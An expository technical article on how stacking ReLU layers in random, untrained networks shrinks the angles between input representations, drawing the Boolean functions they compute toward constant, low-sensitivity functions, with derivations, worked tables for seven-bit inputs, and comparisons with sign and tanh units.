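# How depth drives random ReLU networks toward constant and insensitive functions

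## Random networks as a source of Boolean functions

A neural network that reads a string of bits and outputs yes or no computes a Boolean function. Before training, its random weights determine which function that is. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs) as hidden units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Adding layers to a random ReLU network tends to produce functions whose output changes less often when one input bit flips. *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (Mozeika, Li and Saad, 2020) showed that only constant functions remain in the limit of very wide and very deep ReLU networks.

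A Boolean function of n bits assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 2^n possible inputs. The list of these outputs is the function's truth table. Each entry can take either value, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. Much of the experimental work uses n = 7, which gives 128 inputs and 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer can run a network on all 128 inputs, but there are far too many functions to list.

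### The network and its random weights

In a fully connected network every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. It multiplies those numbers by weights, adds them up, and adds a constant of its own, the bias term. With L hidden layers, the computation on an input x runs as follows:

- h₁ = W₁x + b₁
- hₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁ max(0, hₗ) + bₗ₊₁, for l = 1, …, L
- f(x) = 1 if the last h is greater than 0, and f(x) = 0 otherwise

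The W's are tables of weights, the b's are lists of bias terms, and the maximum applies to each unit separately. The last h is a single number, which the threshold turns into a bit. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) uses the same definition, apart from small differences in notation. L is the depth, and N, the number of units in a hidden layer, is the width of that layer. At L = 0 the network has no hidden layer and is a single threshold unit, the perceptron.

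A random network is an untrained network whose weights are drawn at random. Weights and biases usually come from normal distributions with mean zero. The variance is σ_w²/n for a weight, where n is the number of incoming units, and σ_b² for a bias. He scaling, a common choice, sets σ_w² = 2 and all biases to zero. The factor of 2 compensates for the ReLU, which on average halves the squared size of a symmetric signal.

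Without bias terms, the weight scale has no effect on the Boolean function. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the final sum, and the thresholded output depends only on that sign. Mingard and colleagues note this for the perceptron, and the argument also applies to ReLU layers because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for positive c.

Each draw of the weights yields one function, and the function prior P(f) is the probability that this function is f. (The literature often calls an uneven prior a "bias", which is unrelated to bias terms.) Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated the prior by counting how often each function appeared. Their network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output, and they drew its parameters up to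 10^10 times. Some functions appeared many times, although the chance of seeing even one function twice in that many draws would be about 10^−19 if all 2^128 functions were equally likely. A function's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank. This curve puts the most common function near 1 percent of all draws and, when extended to the rarest functions, spans some 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the parameters made very little difference.

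Limited capacity does not explain this. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that their network can express almost all of the 2^128 functions, and a single hidden layer of 2^(n−1) units, 64 in this case, can express all of them if it has bias terms. But random weights hardly ever produce any particular complicated function.

### The link to training

Researchers study untrained networks for what they may show about trained ones. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves through the space of weights, so a function that fills a large part of that space should be easier to reach than one that fills a small part. The simplest version of this idea is guess and check, which draws random networks and keeps only those that fit the training data. The functions computed by the remaining networks follow the function prior, restricted to functions that match the data. The expected number of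 draws needed to find a match is one divided by the prior probability of a match, so a simple target may take only a few, as *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

A learner needs some such preference because many functions fit the same data. With 64 of the 128 outputs known, 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, still fit. A learner that chooses uniformly among them predicts the other 64 outputs no better than chance. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its baseline. A preference for constant or insensitive functions may or may not help.

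How closely gradient descent resembles guess and check is also an empirical question. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the data. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) examines whether any preference present at initialization is still visible after training. Guess and check itself never produces a function with prior probability zero, whatever the data. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) applies the Bayesian form of this argument to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For long enough inputs, the functions with prior probability zero under a transformer are those in which every input has at least one bit whose flip changes the output.

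### Average sensitivity and class balance

A Boolean function's sensitivity at an input is the number of the input's n bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. Its average sensitivity is the mean of this count over all 2^n inputs, as defined in *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (Diakonikolas, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2009). *Influence and Stability* (Bun, 2022) gives a geometric version. If the inputs are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one bit, the average sensitivity is n times the fraction of edges whose two ends have different outputs.

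A constant function scores 0. A function that copies one bit of its input scores 1, since only flipping that bit changes the output. Parity, which outputs 1 when the input contains an odd number of ones, changes with every flip, so it scores n, the maximum. In a function picked uniformly at random, every entry in the truth table is an independent coin toss, so the outputs at the two ends of an edge differ half the time and the expected score is n/2. For seven bits, most functions score close to the expected 3.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.17.

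If random networks favor functions with low average sensitivity, the preference must come from the networks, because Boolean functions with low average sensitivity are exactly as numerous as those with high average sensitivity. Taking the exclusive-or of a function with parity pairs the two kinds. Wherever flipping one input bit left the original function's output unchanged, it now changes the output, and the reverse, so a function of n inputs with average sensitivity s becomes one with n − s. For average sensitivity, this resolves a concern that *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* raises about its own results, that random networks might produce insensitive functions only because there are more of them. Other architectures share the preference with ReLU networks. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean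 Functions* (2022) reports that random transformers and random LSTMs, an older recurrent design, both have lower sensitivity than a randomly drawn Boolean function.

The other measure ignores which inputs are neighbors and only counts outputs. The ones count T is the number of inputs that a function maps to 1, and p = T/2^n is their share. Mingard and colleagues in 2019 summarized the balance between the two classes by the entropy

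H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a balanced one, with as many ones as zeros. The same word has another use in this literature. The entropy in Mozeika and colleagues describes how widely the prior spreads over different functions. A prior split evenly between the two constant functions has one bit of that entropy, while every function it produces has a class-balance entropy of zero.

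For seven bits the standard examples come out like this:

| Function | Ones count T | Class-balance entropy | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on a single input only | 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Copy one bit | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of the bits | 64 | 1 | 2.19 |
| Uniformly random function | about 64 | about 0.99 | about 3.5 |
| Parity | 64 | 1 | 7 |

The textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) derives most of these sensitivities for general n. Copying a bit and parity are both balanced functions, but they have the lowest and highest sensitivity of any balanced function, respectively. The gap persists when several bits can flip at once. If each bit flips independently with probability 0.1, the copied bit changes 10 percent of the time and the parity of seven bits changes about 40 percent of the time, by a formula in *From Approximation to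 Emergence* (Zhao, 2026).

The function with one exceptional input is also insensitive, but because it is almost constant. The exceptional input has seven sensitive bits, its seven neighbors have one each, and the other 120 inputs have none, so the average is 14/128 sensitive bits per input.

A low average sensitivity limits how balanced a function can be. By the Poincaré inequality, 4p(1 − p) ≤ average sensitivity, so a balanced function has an average sensitivity of at least 1. A sharper inequality in O'Donnell implies that a seven-bit function with an average sensitivity of 0.5 has at most 8 of its 128 inputs in the smaller class. A mean over many random networks is harder to interpret. The mean could be 0.5 because every network computes the AND of four bits, which has an average sensitivity of exactly 0.5, or because half the networks copy one input bit and the other half are constant.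 Distinguishing these cases also requires the distribution of T.

No single threshold unit on an odd number of bits is more sensitive than majority. At n = 7, majority has a sensitivity of 2.19, so every function a perceptron (L = 0) can express is well below a typical random function in sensitivity. Hidden layers remove this limit, which makes it less obvious that adding them to a random network should reduce sensitivity.

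### Two ways of writing the bits

Some papers use 0 and 1 for the input bits, and others use −1 and 1. This choice changes the vectors that enter the first layer, but not how the truth table, the ones count and the average sensitivity are defined. In networks without bias terms, each coding has a quirk.

With inputs in {0,1}^n, the all-zero string makes every weighted sum zero in every layer, so the output is 0 for any choice of weights. The network therefore cannot compute the constant function 1, and with seven input bits T cannot exceed 127.

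With inputs in {−1,1}^n, two strings that differ in every bit are negatives of each other. If a single threshold unit computes the sum s for one, it computes −s for the other, so their outputs are always opposite (a sum of exactly zero has probability zero) and, for n = 7, T is 64 on every draw. Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that the same unit on {0,1}^7 is equally likely to have any T from 0 to 127. At L = 0, then, whether a constant function can occur depends only on the coding. A ReLU layer breaks the antisymmetry, because max(0, s) and max(0, −s) are not negatives of each other. In their samples, the distribution of T for {−1,1} inputs soon came to resemble the one for {0,1} inputs as they added layers.

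The angle between neighboring inputs also depends on the coding. In {−1,1}^n all inputs have the same length, and flipping one bit rotates the vector by an angle with cosine 1 − 2/n, about 44 degrees for seven bits. In {0,1}^n the angle depends on the number of ones in the string. A string with a single one is 45 degrees from a neighbor with two, while a string with six ones is only 22 degrees from the string with seven. Adding an input that always equals 1 is equivalent to adding bias terms in the first layer, and it removes both quirks.

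### Very wide layers

Most of the exact results concern the infinite-width limit, an idealization in which the number of units in every hidden layer goes to infinity. This limit simplifies the analysis because the hidden-layer statistics that matter become deterministic.

With the outputs of one hidden layer held fixed, each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of them. Because the weights are Gaussian, the sum for an input x is a Gaussian random number. The sum for a second input x′ uses the same weights, so the two sums are correlated. Without bias terms, their covariance is σ_w² times the average, over the N units of the layer below, of the product of a unit's outputs on x and x′. In a narrow layer that average varies from one draw of the weights to the next. As N grows it settles on a fixed value, as the share of heads does in a long run of coin tosses. Repeating the step layer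 by layer gives a fixed table of covariances, 128 by 128 for seven-bit inputs.

We can then sample a Boolean function by drawing 128 correlated Gaussian numbers from the last table and writing 1 for each positive number and 0 for the rest. Mozeika and colleagues derive the function prior in this form, with −1 in place of 0. Real layers are finite, but Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the Gaussian approximation matched the probabilities that finite networks assign to training data very well, although the limit leaves out some effects of narrow layers.

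Since thresholding discards the size of each number, only the correlations in the table affect the function. Each correlation is the cosine of the angle θ_L between the last hidden layer's output vectors for two inputs. In a wide network without bias terms, depth can change the function prior only by changing these angles, and each ReLU layer shrinks them.

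## How each ReLU layer brings two inputs closer together

If the representations of two inputs are at an angle θ after one hidden layer, they are at a smaller angle θ′ after the next. In the infinite-width limit, and without bias terms, a fixed rule gives the new angle:

cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

Angles are in radians. The rule has no adjustable parameters. The weight scale cancels because it stretches both vectors by the same factor, and the rule depends only on the angle between the two inputs. For the first hidden layer, θ is θ_0, the angle between the input vectors. The rule covers every input except the all-zero string in the {0,1} coding, which has no direction.

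### Deriving the rule

A single unit in the new layer computes a weighted sum for each of the two inputs. Dividing each sum by its standard deviation gives a and b, which are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation cos θ. Up to a constant factor, the unit outputs max(0, a) for the first input and max(0, b) for the second.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by the product of their lengths. In a very wide layer these sums turn into averages over the random draw of a and b, so

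cos θ′ = (average of max(0, a) · max(0, b)) / (average of max(0, a)²)

The denominator is 1/2, since a² averages 1 and the ReLU keeps only the positive half of a symmetric distribution.

The numerator takes some geometry. Only the part of the weight vector that lies in the plane of the two representation vectors affects a and b. This part is a two-dimensional Gaussian vector, which is equally likely to point in any direction and whose squared length r² averages 2. If it makes an angle ψ with the first representation vector, then a = r cos ψ and b = r cos(ψ − θ). Both are positive when ψ lies between θ − π/2 and π/2, an arc of width π − θ. Everywhere else at least one of the two outputs is zero, and so is their product. The average product is therefore

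2 · (1/2π) · ∫ cos ψ cos(ψ − θ) dψ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / (2π)

where the integral runs over that arc. Dividing by 1/2 gives the rule.

Several other derivations give the same formula. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, evaluate the average product using integration by parts and use the law of large numbers to replace sums with averages. *Sparsity-depth Tradeoff in Infinitely Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2023) treats a more general network in which only a chosen fraction of the units is active. When that fraction is one half, its result reduces to the ReLU formula through a short trigonometric integral.

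### Why the angle always shrinks

Without the ReLU, a layer would leave the angle unchanged, since the average of ab is cos θ. Units where a and b are both positive contribute some amount J to this average, and by symmetry, units where both are negative also contribute J. In the remaining units, a and b have opposite signs, so their product is negative. If we call their contribution −D, then cos θ = 2J − D.

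The ReLU sets the products in the second and third groups to zero. Only J is left, and dividing by 1/2 turns it into 2J. So

cos θ′ = 2J = cos θ + D

Losing the units where both sums are negative does not change the cosine, because the units where both are positive carry the same information and the division makes up for the missing half. Nothing makes up for the lost negative products, so the cosine rises by D = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π. D is positive for any two inputs that point in different directions, so the angle between them always shrinks.

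We can also see why inputs move closer together by looking at their representations as vectors. ReLU outputs are never negative, so every representation has a component along the direction in which all units are equally active. A unit's output has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and mean square 1/2. The square of the mean, 1/(2π), is 1/π of the mean square, so about 32 percent of every representation's squared length lies along this common direction.

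Orthogonal inputs are the simplest case. Their sums a and b are independent, so the average product of the outputs is the product of the two averages, 1/(2π). After one layer their correlation is 1/π, or 0.32, all of it from the common component. Further layers raise it to 0.49, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74. The common component of each layer's output adds the same amount to a unit's sum in the next layer for every input, so it acts like a random bias.

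For opposite inputs, b = −a, so no unit is active for both, and the correlation after one layer is 0, as Cho and Saul point out in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*. Their representations also share the common component, but the remaining parts point in partly opposite directions, and their negative contribution to the correlation exactly cancels the positive contribution of the common component. From the second layer on, opposite inputs behave like a pair that started out orthogonal.

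A small calculation confirms that the common component is responsible. If we subtract the average, 1/√(2π), from every unit's output and rescale the weights so that the sums keep a variance of 1, the new correlation is (cos θ′ − 1/π)/(1 − 1/π), with cos θ′ from the ReLU rule. Two neighboring inputs in {−1,1}^7, which differ in one bit, start with a correlation of 0.71 and an angle of 44 degrees. An ordinary ReLU layer raises the correlation to 0.76 and reduces the angle to 40 degrees. The layer with the average removed lowers the correlation to 0.65 and increases the angle to about 50 degrees. If we repeat the modified layer, the correlation between every pair of distinct inputs moves toward 0. The ReLU's flat half therefore brings inputs together only through the positive average it leaves in the outputs.

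### How fast the angle closes

Applying the rule repeatedly gives these angles, in degrees:

| Layers L | Opposite inputs | Orthogonal inputs | Neighbors in {−1,1}^7 | 3π/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 90 | 44.4 | – |
| 1 | 90 | 71.4 | 40.5 | – |
| 2 | 71.4 | 60.4 | 37.2 | – |
| 5 | 47.1 | 42.6 | 30.1 | – |
| 10 | 31.3 | 29.4 | 23.1 | 54.0 |
| 20 | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.9 | 27.0 |
| 50 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
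| 100 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.4 |

A larger angle always leads to a larger angle in the next layer, so the order of pairs by angle never changes. The column for opposite inputs therefore gives an upper limit for all pairs. After ten layers, no two inputs are more than about 31 degrees apart.

The first layers account for most of the reduction in angle. One layer halves an angle of 180 degrees and reduces a right angle by a fifth, but it reduces an angle of 10 degrees by less than 2 percent. This is because D comes only from units in which a and b have opposite signs. When the angle is small, these units are rare, a share θ/π of the total, and a and b are both close to zero in them, so the size of their product averages about θ²/3. Multiplying this average by the share of units gives D ≈ θ³/(3π).

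To turn this into a change of angle, note that lowering a small angle from θ to θ′ raises its cosine by about θ(θ − θ′). Setting this equal to D gives

θ′ ≈ θ − θ²/(3π)

The fraction of the angle that a layer removes is therefore about θ/(3π), which itself goes to zero as the angle closes. The recursion is easier to follow in terms of 1/θ. Taking reciprocals gives 1/θ′ ≈ 1/θ + 1/(3π), so each layer adds the same constant, and after L layers

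1/θ_L ≈ 1/θ_0 + L/(3π)

When L is large, the second term dominates and θ_L ≈ 3π/L, or 540/L degrees. The sum of the terms this approximation drops grows only logarithmically with L. These terms make the true angles somewhat smaller, so the table shows 4.7 to 4.9 degrees at 100 layers, while 3π/L gives 5.4. For these pairs, the formula that keeps 1/θ_0 is within about 7 percent of the true angle at that depth.

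This is slow compared with the exponential decay that repeated operations often produce. If each layer removed 10 percent of the angle, 100 layers would shrink a right angle to about 0.002 degrees. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, trace the slow rate to the slope of the curve that maps the old correlation to the new one. This slope, 1 − θ/π, is the factor by which a layer multiplies a small difference between two correlations. It is below 1 at every angle greater than zero, and Mingard and colleagues used this to prove that each added layer raises the correlation of every pair that isn't already perfectly correlated. But the slope approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1, so when two inputs are almost perfectly correlated, a layer removes only a small fraction of the remaining gap.

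Hayou and colleagues also plotted the output of a random ReLU network with 20 layers of 100 units each under He scaling. The output still varied considerably across the inputs. This fits the table, where pairs that began at least 90 degrees apart are still 18 or 19 degrees apart after 20 layers.

### The starting angle stops mattering

In the formula for 1/θ_L, the starting angle contributes a fixed amount while the contribution from depth keeps growing, so pairs with different starting angles end up with nearly the same angle. An orthogonal pair starts about twice as far apart as two neighbors in {−1,1}^7, but is 27 percent farther apart after 10 layers and only 4 percent farther apart after 100.

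The angles between neighbors in {0,1}^7, which start between 22 and 45 degrees, also shrink. After ten layers, an angle of 45 degrees falls to about 23, and one of 22 degrees falls to about 15. After a hundred layers, they are 4.7 and 4.3 degrees.

So depth removes two kinds of information. All the inputs gather around one direction, and they also become equally far from one another. In a sufficiently deep network, an input is almost as close to a string that differs from it in every bit as to one that differs in a single bit. This second effect is easy to miss in the correlations, which are all close to 1 by then, but it appears when we compare the small gaps that remain.

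How many layers this takes depends on how close the inputs start. The depth term in 1/θ_L equals the starting term at L = 3π/θ_0, which is roughly the depth at which a small angle has halved. This takes about 54 layers for two inputs 10 degrees apart and about 540 for two inputs 1 degree apart. Neighbors in {−1,1}^n start at an angle of roughly 2/√n, so halving it takes about 4.7√n layers, which is 12 for seven bits and about 150 for a thousand bits. So when inputs have many bits, a network of ordinary depth brings very different strings much closer together but hardly changes the angle between neighbors.

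These figures are for infinitely wide layers. In layers of finite width, the angle varies with the random draw of the weights, and Jakub and Nica found that it shrinks faster than the infinite-width rule predicts.

### Where the result comes from

Cho and Saul published the formula in 2009 to let support vector machines imitate large neural networks. A support vector machine is a classifier that needs only the similarities between its inputs, as measured by a function called a kernel. Cho and Saul calculated the similarity that one infinitely wide layer of random units would produce, which depends on the angle θ between the inputs through the expression sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ. They then applied the formula to its own output to imitate several layers. They tested up to six layers on two sets of small images, and many of the resulting classifiers did better than support vector machines with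 a standard kernel. Six layers reduce the angle between orthogonal inputs only to 39 degrees, so inputs were still easy to tell apart at these depths.

Researchers later studied what happens at great depth while working on how to choose the random weights before training. According to Hayou and colleagues, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) found that correlations in deep random networks typically approach their limit exponentially, over a characteristic number of layers that depends on the weight and bias scales. This number becomes infinite at certain critical settings. He scaling is the critical setting for ReLU networks, and the exponential law does not apply there. Mingard and colleagues credit Lee and colleagues (2018), among others, with pointing out that all inputs to a very wide and very deep ReLU network become perfectly correlated, so the network tends toward a constant function.

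*On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that correlations still converge to 1 at the critical setting, but more slowly. Hayou and colleagues gave the exact rate in 2019, proving that the gap between the correlation and 1 approaches 9π²/(2L²). For small angles this gap is θ²/2, so the result is equivalent to θ_L ≈ 3π/L. Jakub and Nica list later derivations by Roberts and colleagues (2022) and by Hanin (2023). Hanin's proof also covers layer widths going to infinity in any order, whereas simpler proofs take the limit one layer at a time.

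### Units that keep inputs apart

If the positive average of the ReLU causes the collapse, then units whose outputs average zero should behave differently. The simplest such unit outputs the sign of its weighted sum, +1 or −1. Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, studied random networks of sign units without bias terms. If two strings differ in a share v of their entries, a unit in the next layer gives them different outputs with probability

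(2/π) arctan √(v/(1 − v))

which is the angle between the strings divided by π. For v below one half this is larger than v. Flipping one bit of seven changes 14 percent of the input, then in wide layers about 25, 33, 39 and 43 percent of the units, and the share continues toward 50 percent. Even a tiny difference between two sums becomes a full difference in output if the sums fall on opposite sides of zero.

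The theorems concern networks with n inputs and n units per layer, and noise that flips each input bit independently with a small probability. If the depth grows without bound as n grows, however slowly, then for nearly every draw of the weights the outputs on the original and noisy inputs become uncorrelated, and the function is called noise sensitive. If the depth stays bounded and the final step is itself stable, as a threshold unit is, the function is noise stable, meaning that sufficiently weak noise rarely changes the output. An exception to noise sensitivity occurs at depths far beyond 2^n, where the strings produced by the two inputs have almost certainly become identical or exactly opposite by chance, and stay that way. If the final step treats opposite strings alike, the function is then nearly constant.

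In networks of tanh units, whose activation is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, the effect of depth depends on the regime. Mingard and colleagues describe two regimes, taken from Poole and colleagues (2016) and later papers. In the ordered regime the correlation between inputs goes to 1 with depth, and in the chaotic regime it goes to a lower value, which is 0 when there are no bias terms. They sampled seven-bit functions from tanh networks in both regimes. In the ordered regime, with a bias scale of σ_b = 10, the constant functions became more likely as the networks got deeper. The bias terms supply the common component, since they add the same number to a unit's sum for every input. In the chaotic regime, without bias terms, the prior over functions became more even with depth. In the limit, all 2^64 functions that give opposite outputs to opposite inputs are equally likely.

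The "edge of chaos" is the boundary between the regimes, where the slope at perfect correlation equals 1. Nearly identical inputs move closer together if the slope is smaller than 1 and farther apart if it is larger. For tanh units the slope depends on the weight and bias scales, and for sign units it is infinite. For ReLU units without bias terms the slope is 1 at every weight scale, so no weight scale makes them chaotic.

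## How often flipping one input bit changes the output

The output bit changes only if the network's final sum changes sign. After L hidden layers, the final sums for two inputs are Gaussian numbers with correlation cos θ_L, and they have opposite signs with probability

P(different outputs) = θ_L / π

As in the derivation of the angle rule, only the projection of the last layer's weight vector onto the plane of the two representations matters, and its direction is uniformly random. The line perpendicular to this projection separates outputs of 1 from outputs of 0, so two representations at angle θ_L fall on opposite sides with probability θ_L/π.

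In {−1,1}^n every neighboring pair starts at the same angle, given by cos θ_0 = 1 − 2/n, so the expected average sensitivity of a random network is

nθ_L / π

For a fixed n, θ_L approaches 3π/L, so the average sensitivity approaches 3n/L.

### Seven bits, layer by layer

For n = 7, the angle rule gives these first steps, in radians:

- L = 0: cos θ_0 = 5/7 = 0.7143, so θ_0 = 0.7752 and the average sensitivity is 7 × 0.7752/π = 1.73.
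- L = 1: cos θ_1 = [0.6999 + (π − 0.7752) × 0.7143]/π = 0.7608, so θ_1 = 0.7062 and the average sensitivity is 1.57.
- L = 2: cos θ_2 = [0.6490 + (π − 0.7062) × 0.7608]/π = 0.7963, so θ_2 = 0.6496 and the average sensitivity is 1.45.

Continuing in the same way gives the table below.

| Hidden layers L | Angle between neighbors | Chance that one flip changes the output | Average sensitivity | 3n/L |
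|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4° | 24.7% | 1.73 | – |
| 1 | 40.5° | 22.5% | 1.57 | – |
| 2 | 37.2° | 20.7% | 1.45 | – |
| 4 | 32.2° | 17.9% | 1.25 | – |
| 8 | 25.4° | 14.1% | 0.99 | – |
| 16 | 18.1° | 10.1% | 0.70 | 1.31 |
| 32 | 11.6° | 6.4% | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 6.8° | 3.8% | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 3.7° | 2.1% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Uniformly random function | – | 50% | 3.5 | – |

A random threshold unit has half the sensitivity of a uniformly random function. With eight hidden layers, mean sensitivity falls just below 1, the minimum for a balanced function, so some of the functions must be unbalanced. At 128 layers, only about 9 of the cube's 448 edges connect inputs with different outputs, on average, compared with 7 for a function that is constant except at one input.

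With inputs in {0,1}^7, the angle between neighbors varies, so the average must be taken over all 448 edges. At L = 0 the average is 1.25, which is lower than 1.73 because neighboring strings with many ones are separated by small angles. Depth cannot reduce this average to zero if the network has no bias terms, because the all-zero string always gets the output 0, while each of its seven neighbors gets a 1 half the time. These seven edges alone contribute 0.055 to the average.

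### Longer inputs

For large n, where θ_0 is about 2/√n, the approximation 1/θ_L ≈ 1/θ_0 + L/(3π) gives

average sensitivity ≈ n / (1.57√n + L/3)

The first term in the denominator comes from the length of the input and the second from depth. They are equal at about 4.7√n layers, the depth that halves the angle between neighbors and therefore the one-bit flip rate. The exact rule gives these average sensitivities:

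| Bits n | Uniformly random function | L = 0 | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.5 | 1.73 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 50 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 19 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 64 | 62 | 52 |

With 10,000 input bits, a random threshold unit is nearly 80 times less sensitive than a uniformly random function, and adding ten hidden layers lowers the sensitivity by only another 2 percent. Almost all of the insensitivity comes from the length of the input. Each bit contributes one small term in a sum of 10,000, so flipping it rarely changes the sum's sign.

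Depth makes outputs agree much faster for unrelated strings than for strings that differ in one bit. Two long random strings are nearly orthogonal, so a threshold unit gives them different outputs half the time. With five hidden layers the outputs differ 24 percent of the time, and with ten layers 16 percent, almost regardless of n.

### The nearest string with a different output

Average sensitivity only counts single flips. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, asked how many bits have to change before the output does. They worked with very wide networks of fixed depth and let n grow. For inputs in {−1,1}^n, they found that the nearest string with a different output is at an average distance of at least

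√(n / (2π ln n))

In a random ReLU network, the nearest input string that gives a different output is about 5 flips away for 1,000-bit inputs and 13 flips away for 10,000-bit inputs. In a uniformly random function, it is almost always one flip away.

The proof compares the number of strings at a given distance with the probability that each has a different output. Let z be the final sum for the starting string, divided by its standard deviation. Without bias terms, flipping h bits changes this standardized sum by a random amount with variance about 4h/n, so the probability that it crosses zero is roughly exp(−z²n/(8h)). When h is around √n, there are roughly exp((h/2) ln n) strings at distance h. At short distances, there are too few strings to make up for the tiny probability. The two exponents balance at h = (|z|/2)·√(n/ln n). Since |z| averages √(2/π), this gives the mean distance stated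 above.

Below the balance point, the expected number of strings with a different output goes to zero, which establishes the lower bound. Above it, the expected number goes to infinity, but this does not guarantee that most networks have such a string, since a few networks with very many of them could produce the same average. Simulations provide the evidence that the nearest string with a different output is at about the balance point.

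De Palma and colleagues ran their experiments on networks with two hidden layers of n units each, He scaling and no bias terms. Each data point is an average over 1,000 random networks, each tested on one random input string. Starting from that string, a greedy search repeatedly flipped the bit that moved the final sum furthest toward zero, until the output changed. The distances followed √(n/ln n) with a prefactor of 0.405, within 1.5 percent of the theoretical 1/√(2π), or 0.399. A greedy search can miss a shorter route, so they also searched exhaustively on small networks. The two methods gave similar results. With 50 input bits, for example, a single flip could change the output for 45.4 percent of inputs in the exhaustive search and 45.2 percent in the greedy one.

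The paper's second theorem states that if randomly chosen bits flip one at a time, without repeats, the expected number of flips before the output changes is at least a fixed fraction of n. For a uniformly random function, the expected number is two. The proof treats the final sum as a function of the share of bits flipped so far. For long inputs this function is continuous, and it starts away from zero, so it can reach zero only after some positive share of the bits has flipped.

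Each flip changes the standardized sum by a random amount with variance 4/n. If the changes were independent, their total variance would reach 1, the variance of the sum itself, after n/4 flips. This suggests that the output changes after roughly a quarter of the bits are flipped. In the simulations, it took about n/3 flips on average.

For a random threshold unit, only a minority of strings have any sensitive bits. This is why, on 10,000 bits, its average sensitivity can be 64 even though a typical string is 13 flips from the nearest one with a different output. One flip can change the standardized sum by at most about 0.08, so only strings whose sum is that close to zero have sensitive bits. These are about 6 percent of all strings, with around 1,000 sensitive bits each. Similarly, for majority on seven bits, the 70 strings with three or four ones have four sensitive bits each, and the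 other 58 have none.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* calls this distribution over strings the sensitivity profile. In its samples of random transformers, the profile was heavily skewed toward zero under all four methods of drawing the weights.

A function can be simple without being insensitive. Parity has a very short description, but its output changes whenever one input bit is flipped, and De Palma and colleagues conclude that random networks produce it with a probability exponentially small in n. Mingard and colleagues interpret the results of De Palma and colleagues as another sign that random networks favor simple functions, but the parity example shows that a short description alone does not make a function likely.

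### Where depth enters the bounds

The general form of the first bound is

√(n / (2π F′(1) ln n))

Here F gives the correlation between two final sums as a function of the correlation t between their inputs, and F′(1) is its slope at t = 1, where the inputs are identical. A smaller slope means the final sums of close inputs stay more strongly correlated, so the nearest string with a different output is farther away.

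The slope of F is the product of the slopes of all the layers. Without bias terms, each ReLU layer has slope 1 for identical inputs, so F′(1) = 1 at every depth, including L = 0, where F(t) = t. To leading order in n, a random threshold unit therefore has the same bound as a random network with a hundred ReLU layers. The theorem shows that stacking ReLU layers does not destroy the insensitivity that long inputs provide, but it does not establish whether depth adds to it.

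Bias terms make the slope F′(1) smaller than 1. De Palma and colleagues point out that in some tanh networks the slope grows exponentially with depth, which shrinks the prefactor. They present their theorems as valid for any activation function, but the formula for the nearest string holds only if the slope is finite, and it is infinite for the sign units that Jonasson and colleagues studied.

For ReLU networks, the effect of depth comes from the next term of F near t = 1, which is proportional to (1 − t)^(3/2). For a string of 1,000 bits, the nearest string with a different output is about five flips away. Five flips correspond to an angle of 8.1 degrees, and a ReLU layer reduces that angle by about 1.5 percent, so two layers make little difference but fifty make a substantial one. The effect of a fixed number of layers disappears as the number of bits n grows, because the relevant angle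 shrinks, but if n is fixed, the effect of depth eventually dominates as layers are added.

The bound for random flips behaves differently, because a fixed share of flipped bits corresponds to a fixed angle, however long the string is. Flipping a quarter of the bits gives an angle of 60 degrees. At that angle, a threshold unit changes its output a third of the time, a network with two hidden layers 26 percent of the time, and one with ten hidden layers 15 percent. The estimate of n/4 does not capture this drop because it uses only the slope at t = 1. In the deep limit, the output never changes as bits are flipped, and the average reaches n, the value that the theorem assigns to a sequence with no change. All the simulations on random networks used two hidden layers, so they test how the distances grow with n but not how depth affects them.

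A slope of 1 also means that depth largely preserves very short distances. *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick, 2022) proves that when a curve of inputs passes through a random ReLU network with standard initialization, the expected length of the output curve does not grow with depth and shrinks slightly. In a wide, deep network, the curve keeps most of its length while any two points on it end up at a small angle to each other, so it must become more crumpled as depth increases.

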